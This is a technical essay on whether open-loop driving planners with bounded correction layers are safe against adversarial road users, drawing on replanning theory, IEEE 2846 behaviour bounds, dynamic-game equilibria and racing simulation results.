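# Whether open-loop driving plans with bounded corrections are safe against adversarial road users

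## Open-loop plans, bounded corrections and adversarial road users

A motion planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. Many planners first forecast how nearby road users will move, then search for the best path on the assumption that the vehicle's own actions won't change those movements. Because forecasts can be wrong, a faster layer checks the planned path and may brake, steer or abandon the manoeuvre, within limits that the designers set. This approach takes little computation and can tolerate a good deal of ordinary error. It is harder to determine whether it is also safe against a road user who sets out to exploit it.

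A single lane change illustrates most of the problem. An automated vehicle (the "ego vehicle") is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and approaching a slower lorry. A car in the lane to its left is 30 m behind and travelling at the same speed. The planner predicts that this car will hold its speed, calculates that a four-second lane change would end with the same 30 m between them, and starts the manoeuvre. The car behind then accelerates at 2 m/s² to close the gap.

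Three layers of software produce that lane change. The top layer chooses to change lanes rather than stay in lane or slow down. The middle layer turns that choice into a trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point. The bottom layer, control, turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. These layers can run at very different rates. In *MPDM*, Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues describe a planner for a real car that chooses manoeuvres about once a second, while control needs commands at 30 to 50 Hz. They concede that this is too slow for an emergency or an abrupt change, so they require every manoeuvre to yield a safe action at all times on its own.

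Corrections can enter at any of these levels. The upper layers can recompute their outputs from the latest positions, or a checker between trajectory and control can block a bad trajectory. Two recent frameworks add a correction layer around already trained planners. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) keeps the planner frozen, refines its trajectory, checks the result for feasibility by representing vehicles as rectangles, and can still intervene during execution. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based verifier checks each proposed trajectory against a scene representation from a separate detection module.

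### Three things called "open loop"

The phrase has three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

In control theory, open-loop control means sending commands without measuring their effects, like a toaster on a timer. Engineers add feedback because they can't be fully certain about the machine or its surroundings (Antsaklis, 2011, *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*). An automated car is not open-loop in this sense, because its controller keeps measuring the car's own position and steering to correct any drift.

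An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions chosen now, without a model of how anyone will respond to what happens later. *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) calls the usual design "predict and plan" and notes that its predictions stay fixed throughout a planning cycle. The planner treats other vehicles as "unalterable moving obstacles" (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018, *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*). *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) classes such designs as sequential, meaning that the forecast influences the plan or the plan influences the forecast, but not both. A vehicle with excellent feedback control can still plan this way and precisely follow a path into a closing gap.

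In testing, open-loop evaluation means scoring a planner on recorded data. The open-loop task in the original *NuPlan* (2021) benchmark scores the planner's trajectory at every timestep but does not let the planner control the vehicle. Whatever the planner proposes, the car behind does what it did in the recording. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, therefore treat the gap between passive recordings and "what would they have done if" as a basic limit of models that learn from driving logs.

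Closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's actions change what it meets next, removes only part of that limit, because the other vehicles may still be replaying a log. The later nuPlan paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also offers reactive cars, which follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log, on the grounds that their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A closed-loop test result therefore does not guarantee that any other road user reacted to the planner. Even the reactive cars are not adversarial, since they brake when somebody merges too close in front of them.

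A perfect forecast is hard to define when other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, because there is no single future to forecast until the ego vehicle has picked an action. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gives planners the true future of the surrounding traffic, which in non-reactive tests is the recording. In reactive tests, the experimenters have to generate the other cars' futures with the Intelligent Driver Model, because what those cars will do depends on the ego vehicle.

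### What replanning repairs

Few vehicles run a plan to its end. They carry out the first fraction of it, observe the new state and compute a fresh plan. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) give the recipe in its simplest form:

1. Estimate the current state.
2. Fix every future disturbance at a typical value.
3. Solve the resulting problem, which now has no uncertainty in it.
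4. Apply only the first action, observe, and start again.

As a whole, this recipe is a feedback policy, a rule that gives an action for every state that may arise, so the vehicle does react. But the calculation in each pass through step 3 includes no later observations and no later responses by anyone.

The lane change shows what that costs. Suppose the planner goes ahead only while the forecast gap at the end of the manoeuvre is at least 20 m, and that each new forecast takes the other car's latest speed and holds it constant. (The figures are illustrative.)

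| Time since the start | Actual gap | Closing speed | Forecast gap at 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 0 m/s | 30 m |
| 1 s | 29 m | 2 m/s | 23 m |
| 2 s | 26 m | 4 m/s | 18 m |
| 3 s | 21 m | 6 m/s | 15 m |
| 4 s | 14 m | 8 m/s | 14 m |

Every forecast overstates the final gap by ½*ar*², where *a* is the car's acceleration and *r* is the time remaining, so the error shrinks only as the time left to respond does. Faster replanning removes only part of the delay. A planner that replans every 0.5 s rejects the lane change at 2.0 s, and one that replans every 0.05 s rejects it at 1.6 s. Even infinitely fast replanning would take 1.55 s, because the remaining delay comes from the forecast. Extrapolating the car's acceleration as well as its speed would detect this driver sooner, but not one who starts to accelerate later.

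The theory of replanning is encouraging, but it deals with random disturbances rather than adversarial road users. According to the same lecture notes, a planner that averages over random disturbances and re-solves at each step never does worse, in expected cost, than one that commits to its first plan. The guarantee fails for the simple recipe above, which fixes disturbances at typical values. In some problems, constant replanning with that recipe does strictly worse than keeping the first plan. Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues are more optimistic in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*. They find that re-solving a deterministic problem from each new state comes very close to the best possible policy, with an error of fourth order in a small parameter that scales the noise.

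All of these results concern random noise, which does not depend on the ego vehicle's plan, whereas an adversary chooses its actions in response to that plan. Average performance under random disturbances is therefore little evidence of performance under the worst disturbance an adversary could choose. Tests of replanning can have a similar limitation. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) runs predicted ego trajectories over a range of replanning periods, which is useful for measuring how errors build up, but the surrounding traffic comes from recorded logs and cannot respond.

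### Why designers accept the approximation

Planners use fixed forecasts for other vehicles mainly because there are too many joint futures to search. If each vehicle can choose among five manoeuvres (hold speed, speed up, slow down, move left, move right) at each of four moments, one vehicle has 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences. Four vehicles, including the ego vehicle, have 625⁴ joint sequences, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹. With fixed forecasts for the other three, the planner has only 625 to search. Zhang and colleagues look ahead in four blocks of two seconds and replan every 0.05 s. At that rate, the full joint search would require about 3 × 10¹² simulated futures per second, compared with 12,500 for the search with fixed forecasts. They also prune the ego vehicle's own options by allowing at most one change of manoeuvre per cycle, which by their formula leaves 13 sequences for five manoeuvres and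 a depth of four.

This count somewhat overstates the computation needed by planners that model reactions, because many of those joint sequences pass through the same state and can share everything that comes after it. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end and solves each state once. The computation then grows exponentially with the number of vehicles instead of the number of decision points. Fisac and colleagues need eight numbers to describe two cars. A grid with only 20 values for each number would have 2.6 × 10¹⁰ cells, and adding a third car would make it too large to compute.

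To get round this, they use a two-level planner. The upper, "strategic" level models the interaction over five seconds in half-second steps, and reduces the road to the distance between the cars, their relative speed, and the position of one or both across the lanes. For each state and each action of the ego vehicle, it computes how the human driver would probably respond, assuming that responses better for that driver are exponentially more likely. It works backwards from the last step and stores a value *V* for every state. The larger of their two grids has a manageable 226,800 cells.

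The lower, "tactical" level uses realistic vehicle dynamics but looks only half a second ahead, in five steps of 0.1 s, and its plans are open-loop. It maximises

R = Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ, hₜ) + V(g(x_M)),

where *r* is the reward at each step, *x* the state of both cars, *u* and *h* the actions of the ego vehicle and the human, and *g* the translation of the last detailed state *x_M* into the simplified one. The half-second plan thus inherits an estimate of how the next several seconds of give and take will go.

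In simulations where the automated car started behind a human-driven car in the next lane, the tactical planner alone passed the other car but never merged, while both versions of the two-level planner merged in front. Fisac and colleagues then gave the tactical planner a two-second horizon and several starting guesses, which made it too slow for real time, and it still failed to complete an overtaking manoeuvre. This is decent evidence that the two-level planner succeeded because it modelled the human driver's reaction, and not just because it looked further ahead. But the evidence comes from a handful of case studies with two cars, a simulated human and values computed in advance, and success meant getting in front.

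Two side results matter more when the other driver is hostile. When the tactical level also assumed that its own trajectory would influence the human's response, the ego vehicle tried to merge before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. When Fisac and colleagues sufficiently lowered the planner's confidence in its model of the human, it gave up overtaking and stayed behind. A planner that models reactions can be bolder than one with fixed forecasts, but this boldness is justified only if the other driver reacts as modelled. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate their method with a lane change much like the one above. In their simulation, the car behind slows down to make room. They note that the planner would have ruled out the manoeuvre if the simulation had assumed constant speed. If the driver behind speeds up instead, the more sophisticated model looks more dangerous than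 the constant-speed assumption.

Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this by first running a crude simulation in which the surrounding cars respond to nobody, before they trust an interactive one. This check is sensible, but a car that ignores the ego vehicle is not the worst case, since the driver in the lane change is watching the ego vehicle closely.

### What makes a correction bounded

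A bounded correction is a change the vehicle makes to its plan while driving, limited by its authority, delay, duration and trigger. Authority is the largest change in motion that the correction layer may command, in braking and in steering. Delay is the time from the other road user's move to the first actual change in the ego vehicle's motion, including sensing, computing and the build-up of brake pressure. Duration is how long the layer may stay in control. The trigger is the condition that switches it on.

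A specification that gives only the first of these ("the system can brake at 6 m/s²") leaves out most of what matters. Authority also has a direction. In the lane change, braking brings the car behind closer, so the useful correction is to steer back, which works only while there is still room behind the lorry. If the trigger tests the trajectory against the same constant-speed forecast that the planner used, with the same 20 m threshold, it cannot fire before 1.55 s, however strong the brakes or fast the actuators. AutoAgent0's separate detection module guards against errors about what is on the road, but not against a wrong forecast of what a correctly detected car will do.

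### Careless, selfish and hostile

The car behind may have accelerated for quite different reasons, and for the first second nobody could tell them apart.

The other driver may be careless. Rahmani and colleagues describe how a test engineer can model such a driver with psychological parameters, for example as a distracted person who takes in evidence slowly and tolerates a lot of risk. A careless driver can behave in extreme ways but does not look for the planner's weak points. The driver may instead be selfish and only want to keep their place in the queue. Fisac and colleagues simulate a human driver of this kind, whose reward covers both safety and progress. This driver will push ahead but has a reason to stop when a crash is close.

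An adversarial agent is a road user, real or simulated, that chooses its motion to make the ego vehicle crash, stop or break a rule. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains surrounding vehicles on an adversarial reward, so that they learn to make the driving agents under test fail. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes short-sighted attacks, which pick the most damaging single step, from strategic attacks, which coordinate several steps towards a failure.

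Careless, selfish and hostile drivers respond differently when the ego vehicle starts to correct. A careless driver may not notice, and a selfish one will probably back off. A hostile driver will try to exploit the correction, so corrections large enough to handle every careless driver may still fail against a hostile one because they are predictable.

### Safe in what sense

"Is this planner safe?" has no answer until somebody fills in three blanks: against whom, within which limits, and what counts as safe. The strictest version can be written compactly. Let κ be the rule that the planner and its correction layer jointly amount to, *W* the set of motions that the adversary may choose from, and *C* the set of states in which the ego vehicle is in a collision. The planner is safe from a given starting state if

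xₜ ∉ C for every time t and every w ∈ W, when the ego vehicle follows κ.

The condition must hold for every behaviour in *W*, not just on average, so the expected-cost results on replanning do not settle whether a plan is safe. The answer depends almost entirely on what *W* contains. If other road users can only hold their speed, the lane change passes trivially. If they can accelerate without limit, no vehicle on a public road passes, because somebody can always drive into it.

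"No collision" is a flawed standard because it counts crashes against the ego vehicle even when it could not have prevented them, and simulators produce many such crashes. NuPlan cites earlier work in which most failures in closed-loop simulation came from replayed traffic, such as cars that did not react to the ego vehicle and hit it when it was no longer at its recorded position.

"No collision caused" is a more lenient standard, but it needs a rule for assigning causes. Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for distances and responses, in 2017 as an attempt to define such a rule in advance. Under a rule of this kind, the ego vehicle might well be blameless in the lane change because it moved into a 30 m gap at matched speed and the other driver closed the gap.

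The standard "no collision that a careful driver would have avoided" can lead to the opposite verdict on the same crash. A careful driver might have noticed after a second that the car in the mirror was getting closer and moved back behind the lorry. If so, the planner failed, even if it was not to blame. Applying this standard requires a reference driver, a model of what a careful driver would have seen and done, and the verdict is only as reliable as that model.

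None of the three covers an adversary who only wants the ego vehicle to stop. A vehicle that stops for every threat may avoid every collision and still give that adversary what they want. The nuPlan closed-loop score, as Rahmani and colleagues describe it, falls to zero for a failure to make progress as well as for a crash.

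## Listing the reactions that the plan ignores

Every planner already contains some version of *W*, the set of motions that other road users may choose from, because every forecast rules out some motions. In the lane change, forecasting constant speed means assuming that the car behind will neither accelerate nor brake for four seconds. Few engineers would endorse that assumption if they saw it written down. The first step is therefore to write it down, which is mostly clerical work.

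IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), helps with this by listing a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. For each motion property of each type of road user in each basic scenario, the developer decides whether the property matters for safety and, if it does, sets a bound on it (IEEE, 2022). Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, state that a property matters if it could bring the road user closer to the ego vehicle.

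For a car behind the ego vehicle, which is what the car in the next lane becomes once the lane change is under way, IEEE's sample gives three bounds:

- its acceleration is at most α_max
- when it brakes, it brakes at no less than β_min
- its driver responds within ρ_max seconds

The bound on acceleration is a maximum, and the car's engine imposes some maximum even if the designer has chosen the wrong value. The bounds on braking and response time assume that the other driver cooperates. No physical limit enforces them, so a hostile driver can violate both by not braking.

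Kinematic bounds are only part of what a planner takes for granted. A usable checklist for an open-loop planner has at least five entries.

| Assumption | How to recognise it in the planner | Interaction that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts do not depend on the ego plan | The forecaster gives the same output for two different ego plans | A driver closes a gap because the ego vehicle is moving into it |
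| Others brake and accelerate within limits | Fixed values in the forecaster or in the safety distances | The car ahead brakes harder than assumed, or the car behind does not brake |
| Others respect right of way | Forecasts that always stop other vehicles at a red light or give-way line | A driver goes through, or starts to give way and then goes |
| At most one road user is hostile | Safety checks that take the other road users one by one | Two road users, each manageable alone, close both ways out |
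| Every road user is visible | Checks that cover only detected objects | Someone emerges from behind a parked van |

### Where the limits come from

IEEE 2846 gives its bounds as symbols. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to choose and validate their values. In early 2022, IEEE counted only two regulatory precedents for such values. UN rules for automated lane keeping classify any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE interprets this as a statement about what is foreseeable, although the rule concerns the automated vehicle's own braking. A German regulation lets designers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A designer who took 5 m/s² as the limit for the car ahead would be assuming half the maximum in the German regulation.

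The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition is sensible for ordinary traffic, but it depends on frequency, and an adversary picks rare behaviour on purpose. For example, the studies that IEEE collected put average pedestrian speeds at crossings between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, but the maximum for jaywalkers was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in another, which is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Crossing a 3.5 m lane takes 2.3 s at 1.5 m/s, 0.8 s at 4.6 m/s and 0.3 s at 12.4 m/s. A car at 50 km/h covers 32 m, 11 m and 4 m in those times. No car can drive through a town at a normal speed if it has to allow for a pedestrian moving at 12.4 m/s at every kerb, so the designer has to assume a limit below what is physically possible.

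Recorded traffic is the obvious source for that line. Certad and colleagues used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and took the largest recorded value of each property as its bound. For road users alongside the ego vehicle, the maximum sideways speed was 0.31 m/s for vehicles, 0.22 m/s for pedestrians and 0.0 m/s for cyclists, the last based on 73 cases. A planner that used the cyclist bound would assume that a cyclist alongside never drifts towards the car.

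The sample is small, but a bigger problem is that this scenario only includes road users whose paths are not expected to cross the ego vehicle's, so the bound reflects only the behavior of people who were staying out of the way. More footage would raise the maxima, but they would still come from people with no reason to exploit the car.

### Right of way, groups and hidden road users

In the intersection scenarios of IEEE 2846, other road users may violate right of way or give it up, and a pedestrian may cross against the signal. A planner that always predicts cross traffic will stop at a red light therefore relies on a stronger assumption than those in the standard.

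The assumption of a single hostile agent is harder to spot because it tends to come from how engineers organise their checks. The bounds in IEEE 2846 apply to each road user separately, and Certad and colleagues split groups of pedestrians walking together into independent cases. Suppose that in the lane change the lorry ahead brakes sharply while the car behind accelerates. If only the lorry brakes, the ego vehicle can finish moving left, and if only the car accelerates, the ego vehicle can drop back behind the lorry. If both happen at once, moving left risks a collision with the car, and dropping back risks one with the lorry. In the notation of the safety condition, a planner that is safe against every motion in *W*₁ and every motion in *W*₂ need not be safe against pairs drawn from *W*₁ × *W*₂. The two drivers don't have to be coordinating, since the lorry driver may be braking for an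 unrelated reason.

The standard has a separate scenario for hidden road users, with bounds on how someone behind a bus or a building might move. This helps because it gives the planner something to assume about a person it hasn't detected. But the IEEE working group excludes prediction and perception errors from the standard's scope, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, whose scope statement keeps both caveats.

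### Open-loop and feedback equilibria

The first entry in the checklist is a forecast that ignores the ego plan. Bounding anyone's motion cannot fix that flaw, because it concerns what each party knows when it chooses, which game theory describes in exact terms.

Let *x*ₜ be the joint state of two vehicles at step *t*, *u*ₜ the ego vehicle's action and *w*ₜ the other driver's, so that xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ). Over a fixed number of steps, the ego vehicle tries to minimize its total cost *J*_E, and the other driver tries to minimize theirs, *J*_A. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither can lower their own cost by changing only their own strategy.

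In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, both players see only the first state and commit to a whole sequence of actions. The sequences *u*\* and *w*\* form such an equilibrium if

J_E(u\*, w\*) ≤ J_E(u, w\*) for every sequence u, and
J_A(u\*, w\*) ≤ J_A(u\*, w) for every sequence w.

These sequences do not adjust if the state later turns out differently, as *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) points out.

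In a feedback Nash equilibrium, both players see the current state at every step and choose rules, κₜ(x) for the ego vehicle and μₜ(x) for the other driver. The definition works backwards from the end. Let *V*_E,ₜ₊₁(x) be the ego vehicle's cost from state *x* onwards when both follow their rules after step *t*, and let *ℓ*_E be its cost for a single step. Then

Z_E,ₜ(x, u, w) = ℓ_E(x, u, w) + V_E,ₜ₊₁(f(x, u, w))

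is its cost for a particular pair of actions now, followed by equilibrium play. The rules are in equilibrium if, at every step and in every state,

Z_E,ₜ(x, κₜ(x), μₜ(x)) ≤ Z_E,ₜ(x, u, μₜ(x)) for every action u,

and the mirror-image condition holds for the other driver.

"In every state" includes states that neither player would reach by playing well. If someone makes a mistake or does something odd, the rules are still in equilibrium from the cars' new state. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, call this strong time consistency. *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (2026) calls the continuous-time version Markov-perfect equilibrium. The open-loop definition does not require equilibrium in every state.

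With only one player and no disturbances, the best open-loop sequence and the best feedback rule produce the same trajectory, as Rowold, Langmann and colleagues note in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024). Anyone who learned control theory on a single vehicle can therefore easily miss the difference.

A planner with fixed forecasts does not solve for either equilibrium. It minimises *J*_E(u, ŵ) for some forecast *ŵ*, which need not match what the other driver would want to do.

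A game is zero-sum if one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so that J_A = −J_E. This is the natural model of an adversary who cares about nothing except making the ego vehicle fail. A single cost *J* then describes the whole game, and the open-loop conditions collapse into one line:

J(u\*, w) ≤ J(u\*, w\*) ≤ J(u, w\*).

The left half of that line is a security guarantee. If the ego vehicle sticks to *u*\*, no choice by the adversary can raise J above J(u\*, w\*).

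### Left or right

Such a pair may not exist. Suppose the ego vehicle and an adversary approach each other, each must go left or right, and they collide if their choices match. The ego vehicle's loss is 1 if they collide and 0 otherwise.

If the ego vehicle commits first and the adversary is watching, the adversary matches the choice, and the ego vehicle loses whichever side it picked. If the adversary has to commit first, the ego vehicle takes the other side and always escapes. In symbols,

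min over u of max over w of J(u, w) = 1, but max over w of min over u of J(u, w) = 0.

The outcome depends on the order of moves. If both choose simultaneously, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the ego vehicle could do better by switching when the choices match and the adversary could when they differ. The ego vehicle can reduce the chance of a collision to one half by tossing a coin, but only if the adversary cannot see the result before choosing.

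On a road, the driver who effectively moves second is the one who can still change course when the other no longer can. This depends on reaction times, speeds and tyres, so replanning alone doesn't determine it. A planner that recomputes its path 20 times a second still moves first if its car is too far into a swerve to abort it.

The same circular reasoning occurs in racing. Rowold and colleagues describe a driver who wants to pass a leader who is on the left side of the track. The driver's instinct is to go right, but the leader will expect that and block. The driver then thinks of staying left, but the leader will expect that too. Their planning algorithm, which searches for an equilibrium by repeated approximation, can oscillate here without settling, so they cap the number of iterations and use whatever plan it has reached. They found that these failures were sporadic and seemed not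 to matter, because the planner recovered within a few planning steps. But their simulated opponents were trying to overtake, not to keep the planner oscillating.

### When a fixed plan is as good as feedback

The left-right game makes committing first look hopeless, but other games are kinder. Let both players choose a number, with

J(u, w) = u² + 2uw − w².

Against an adversary who plays well, the ego vehicle gains nothing by waiting. If the ego vehicle commits to *u* first, the adversary's best reply is *w* = *u*, which gives a cost of 2*u*², so the ego vehicle should pick *u* = 0 for a cost of 0. If the ego vehicle moves second, its best reply is *u* = −*w*, which gives a cost of −2*w*², so the adversary picks *w* = 0 and the cost is again 0.

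Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *More Information is Not Always Better*, prove a result of this kind for a broad class of two-player zero-sum games with many steps, where the motion may be nonlinear and the objective functions need not have the bowl and dome shapes of the example. They work with local equilibria, in which neither player can gain by a small change of strategy. Their main result is that a local feedback equilibrium that meets certain sufficiency conditions (roughly, that its curvature rules out a flat spot or a false optimum) is also a local open-loop equilibrium, so the same trajectory solves both problems.

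In the proof, each player's feedback problem is the open-loop problem with an added constraint that the opponent will follow its rule at every later step. A Lagrange multiplier on that constraint measures how much the player's cost would change if the opponent's later action shifted slightly. At equilibrium the opponent's action is already optimal for the opponent, so a slight shift makes no first-order difference to the opponent's cost. In a zero-sum game the player's cost is the negative of the opponent's, so the player also gains nothing to first order by nudging the opponent, and the multiplier is zero. Gupta and colleagues show this for the last step and then work backward to the first. With the multipliers at zero, the feedback conditions reduce to the open-loop ones.

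A fixed plan computed against an adversary can be locally as secure for the ego vehicle as a feedback policy, so a plan is not unsafe just because it is open-loop. Even an adversary that knows the entire plan in advance may be unable to worsen the ego vehicle's outcome by making small changes to its own actions.

The theorem supports little beyond that. It covers only small deviations from the equilibrium, and a driver who brakes where the equilibrium has them accelerating is making a large one. It also assumes that an equilibrium exists. The left-right game has none in definite choices, and Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (2021) that a feedback equilibrium with constraints may fail to exist because the costs are not convex. Even where an equilibrium exists, security means only that the adversary cannot make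 the outcome worse than the equilibrium, which may itself include a crash, for example if the ego vehicle is already boxed in.

Limits on braking and steering weaken the result further. When each player's commands have hard limits, Gupta and colleagues prove only that the two problems share their first-order conditions, and even that requires an extra assumption. Some strategies that satisfy these conditions are not equilibria. Every real car has hard limits, so the stronger theorem does not directly cover real driving. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the pattern may fail under more general constraints, which include rules such as "stay on the road". The costs must also be smooth, which excludes a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact.

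The theorem's most important limit is that it does not apply to plans computed against benign forecasts. In the small example above, suppose the ego vehicle forecasts w = −1. Its best plan is then u = 1, with an expected cost of −2. An adversary who sees the plan picks w = 1, and the cost is +2. The plan computed against an adversary, u = 0, never costs more than 0. Both plans are open-loop, and their worst-case costs differ because they assume different values of w. The theorem therefore can't be used to defend an ordinary predict-and-plan system.

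### When the other driver has aims of their own

Most road users, including some hostile ones, are playing a general-sum game with the automated car rather than a zero-sum one. A selfish driver doesn't want a crash either, and someone who enjoys making automated cars stop may be unwilling to be hit by one. Gupta and colleagues note that open-loop and feedback equilibria often differ greatly in general-sum games.

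Li and colleagues give an example simple enough to work out by hand. The first agent wants the second to end up at a fixed point, and the second wants to catch the first. At each step, the first agent's cost is

g₁ = (distance of agent 2 from the point)² + (size of agent 1's own move)².

Each agent controls only its own movement. In an open-loop equilibrium, the second agent has committed to all its moves, so the first agent cannot influence it and does best to stand still and save effort. In a feedback equilibrium, the second agent keeps following the first, so the first benefits from moving and leading it to the point. The two trajectories differ even though each kind of equilibrium is unique in this game.

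Li and colleagues also use a highway version, in which one car tries to guide another into a particular lane. A driver can do this only through the other car's reactions, which the open-loop model leaves out. A test that takes the other driver's behaviour from an open-loop equilibrium will therefore never produce a driver who deliberately leads the ego vehicle.

Car racing offers the most direct comparison of the different kinds of planner. Rowold and colleagues simulated two cars on a straight track, with the ego vehicle in front at 30 m/s and a faster opponent starting 50 m behind at 40 m/s. Each car used one of three planners: one with a fixed constant-speed forecast, one that computed an open-loop equilibrium, or one that computed a feedback equilibrium. All of them replanned as they went. For each combination they ran 260 simulations from random positions across the track, and this is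 how often the cars collided:

| Ego vehicle (in front) | Opponent: fixed forecast | Opponent: open-loop | Opponent: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast | 10.77% | 9.62% | 12.74% |
| Open-loop | 0.38% | 0.00% | 10.55% |
| Feedback | 0.39% | 1.94% | 0.00% |

Planners that use fixed forecasts do badly against every opponent. With such a forecast, the leading car also gives way, because it expects the faster car to come straight on. The two equilibrium planners do far better, but the open-loop planner's collision rate rises from zero to 10.55% against a feedback opponent, which is about as bad as having no model of the interaction. The cars almost never crash when each behaves as the other's model expects, but an adversary has no reason to behave that way.

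A second set of runs made the trailing car ten times as averse to collisions and included this change in the leading car's model of it. Most collision rates fell or stayed about the same. But when the leader used a feedback planner and the follower used fixed forecasts, the collision rate rose from 0.39% to 6.72%, and the average time to overtake rose from 8.81 s to 14.42 s. The leader blocked harder because its planner predicted that the follower would avoid a collision, but the follower still planned with a constant-speed forecast. The two-level planner of Fisac and colleagues collided for much the same reason.

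*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) examines the mismatch from the exploiter's side. The simulated opponent plans as if both cars used the same standard solution of the game, but the car behind it uses a much more aggressive one. According to the study, the more aggressively a car acts, the better it performs.

These results may not hold for open-loop and feedback play in general. In Rowold (2023), *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios*, the open-loop solution blocked the opponent and the feedback solution partly gave way. In the example that Rowold and colleagues picked out a year later, it was the other way round. The two solutions in the earlier study differed when the algorithm started from the same initial guess, but when Rowold started the open-loop version from the feedback solution, it stopped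 at once and returned the same trajectories. Some of the difference therefore arises because the games have several equilibria and the result depends on where the search starts. Also, every car in these simulations was penalized for colliding, so even the worst figures in the table come from opponents who were trying not to crash.

### How strong an adversary, and how well informed

An adversary's strength depends on which motions it can make and how much it knows about what the ego vehicle is about to do. Game theory usually treats this knowledge as all or nothing, but *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) places open-loop and feedback play at the two ends of a range. Real road users fall between the two because they see the ego vehicle's position, speed and indicators after a short delay, but don't see its planned path.

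Relying on that path staying secret would be unwise, because anyone who knows a deterministic planner's software and can see roughly what its sensors see can work out the plan. Someone without the software can still learn a good deal from repeated encounters with the same model of car.

A strict safety proof does not depend on what the adversary knows, because the safety condition covers every *w* in *W*, including the choice that a fully informed adversary would make. The adversary's knowledge matters when the planner randomises its choices, or when the analyst wants something weaker than a worst-case proof, such as a realistic test or an estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

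The five adversaries below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but the first two are not strictly ordered. A distracted driver may respond later than any limit the designer assumed, which a law-abiding exploiter never does, so a planner can pass against the exploiter and fail against the distracted driver. Some planners guard only against distraction, on the assumption that nobody means harm. From the third row down, each adversary can do everything the one above it can. The limits in the third row may be those of IEEE 2846 or Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. To be cautious, the last three adversaries are assumed to have knowledge that few real attackers would have.

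| Adversary | Motions available | What they may know about the ego plan | Assumptions they break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporarily distracted | Ordinary driving, with a late or missing response for a limited time | Nothing while the distraction lasts | Response time and minimum braking |
| Law-abiding but exploitative | Any lawful motion within the assumed limits | Visible motion and signals, and habits learned from earlier encounters | Forecasts independent of the ego plan |
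| Hostile within assumed limits | Any motion inside the bounds, timed for the worst moment | The current plan and the planner's rules | Independent forecasts, and right of way unless the limits include it |
| Hostile up to physical limits | Anything that engine, brakes and tyres allow | The current plan and the planner's rules | All of the above, and the limits on braking and acceleration |
| Coordinated group | Several road users, each up to physical limits | The current plan and the planner's rules, with observations shared from places that the ego vehicle cannot see | All of the above, and the assumptions of one hostile agent and full visibility |

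## Calculating what bounded corrections can absorb

Once we have numerical limits on what other road users can do, we can answer much of the question with arithmetic. A hostile driver can push the situation away from the plan at some maximum rate, and the correction layer can offset part of that deviation. The plan is safe only if the remaining deviation fits within the free space on the road.

The simplest model has one dimension. Let *x*ₜ be the deviation from the plan after *t* steps, in metres. At each step the correction layer sees *x*ₜ and applies a correction *u*ₜ. The adversary sees the correction and then applies a push *w*ₜ:

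xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with |uₜ| ≤ U and |wₜ| ≤ W.

(W is a plain number here, the largest push. The set of motions open to the adversary has shrunk to the interval from −W to W.) The adversary does best by always pushing away from zero, and the correction layer by always moving back towards it. Starting from no deviation, the largest deviation after N steps is

D = W + (N − 1) × max(W − U, 0).

With pushes of up to 0.3 m over 20 steps, this gives:

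| Largest correction per step, U | Largest deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 0.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.3 m or more | 0.3 m |

Corrections can't remove the last 0.3 m of deviation, because the adversary's final push comes after the final correction. Increasing the correction authority U beyond 0.3 m doesn't help in this model. If U is below 0.3 m, the deviation grows for as long as the adversary keeps pushing, so the correction layer only delays the point at which the car runs out of room. With 1 m of room and U = 0.2 m, that happens on the ninth push.

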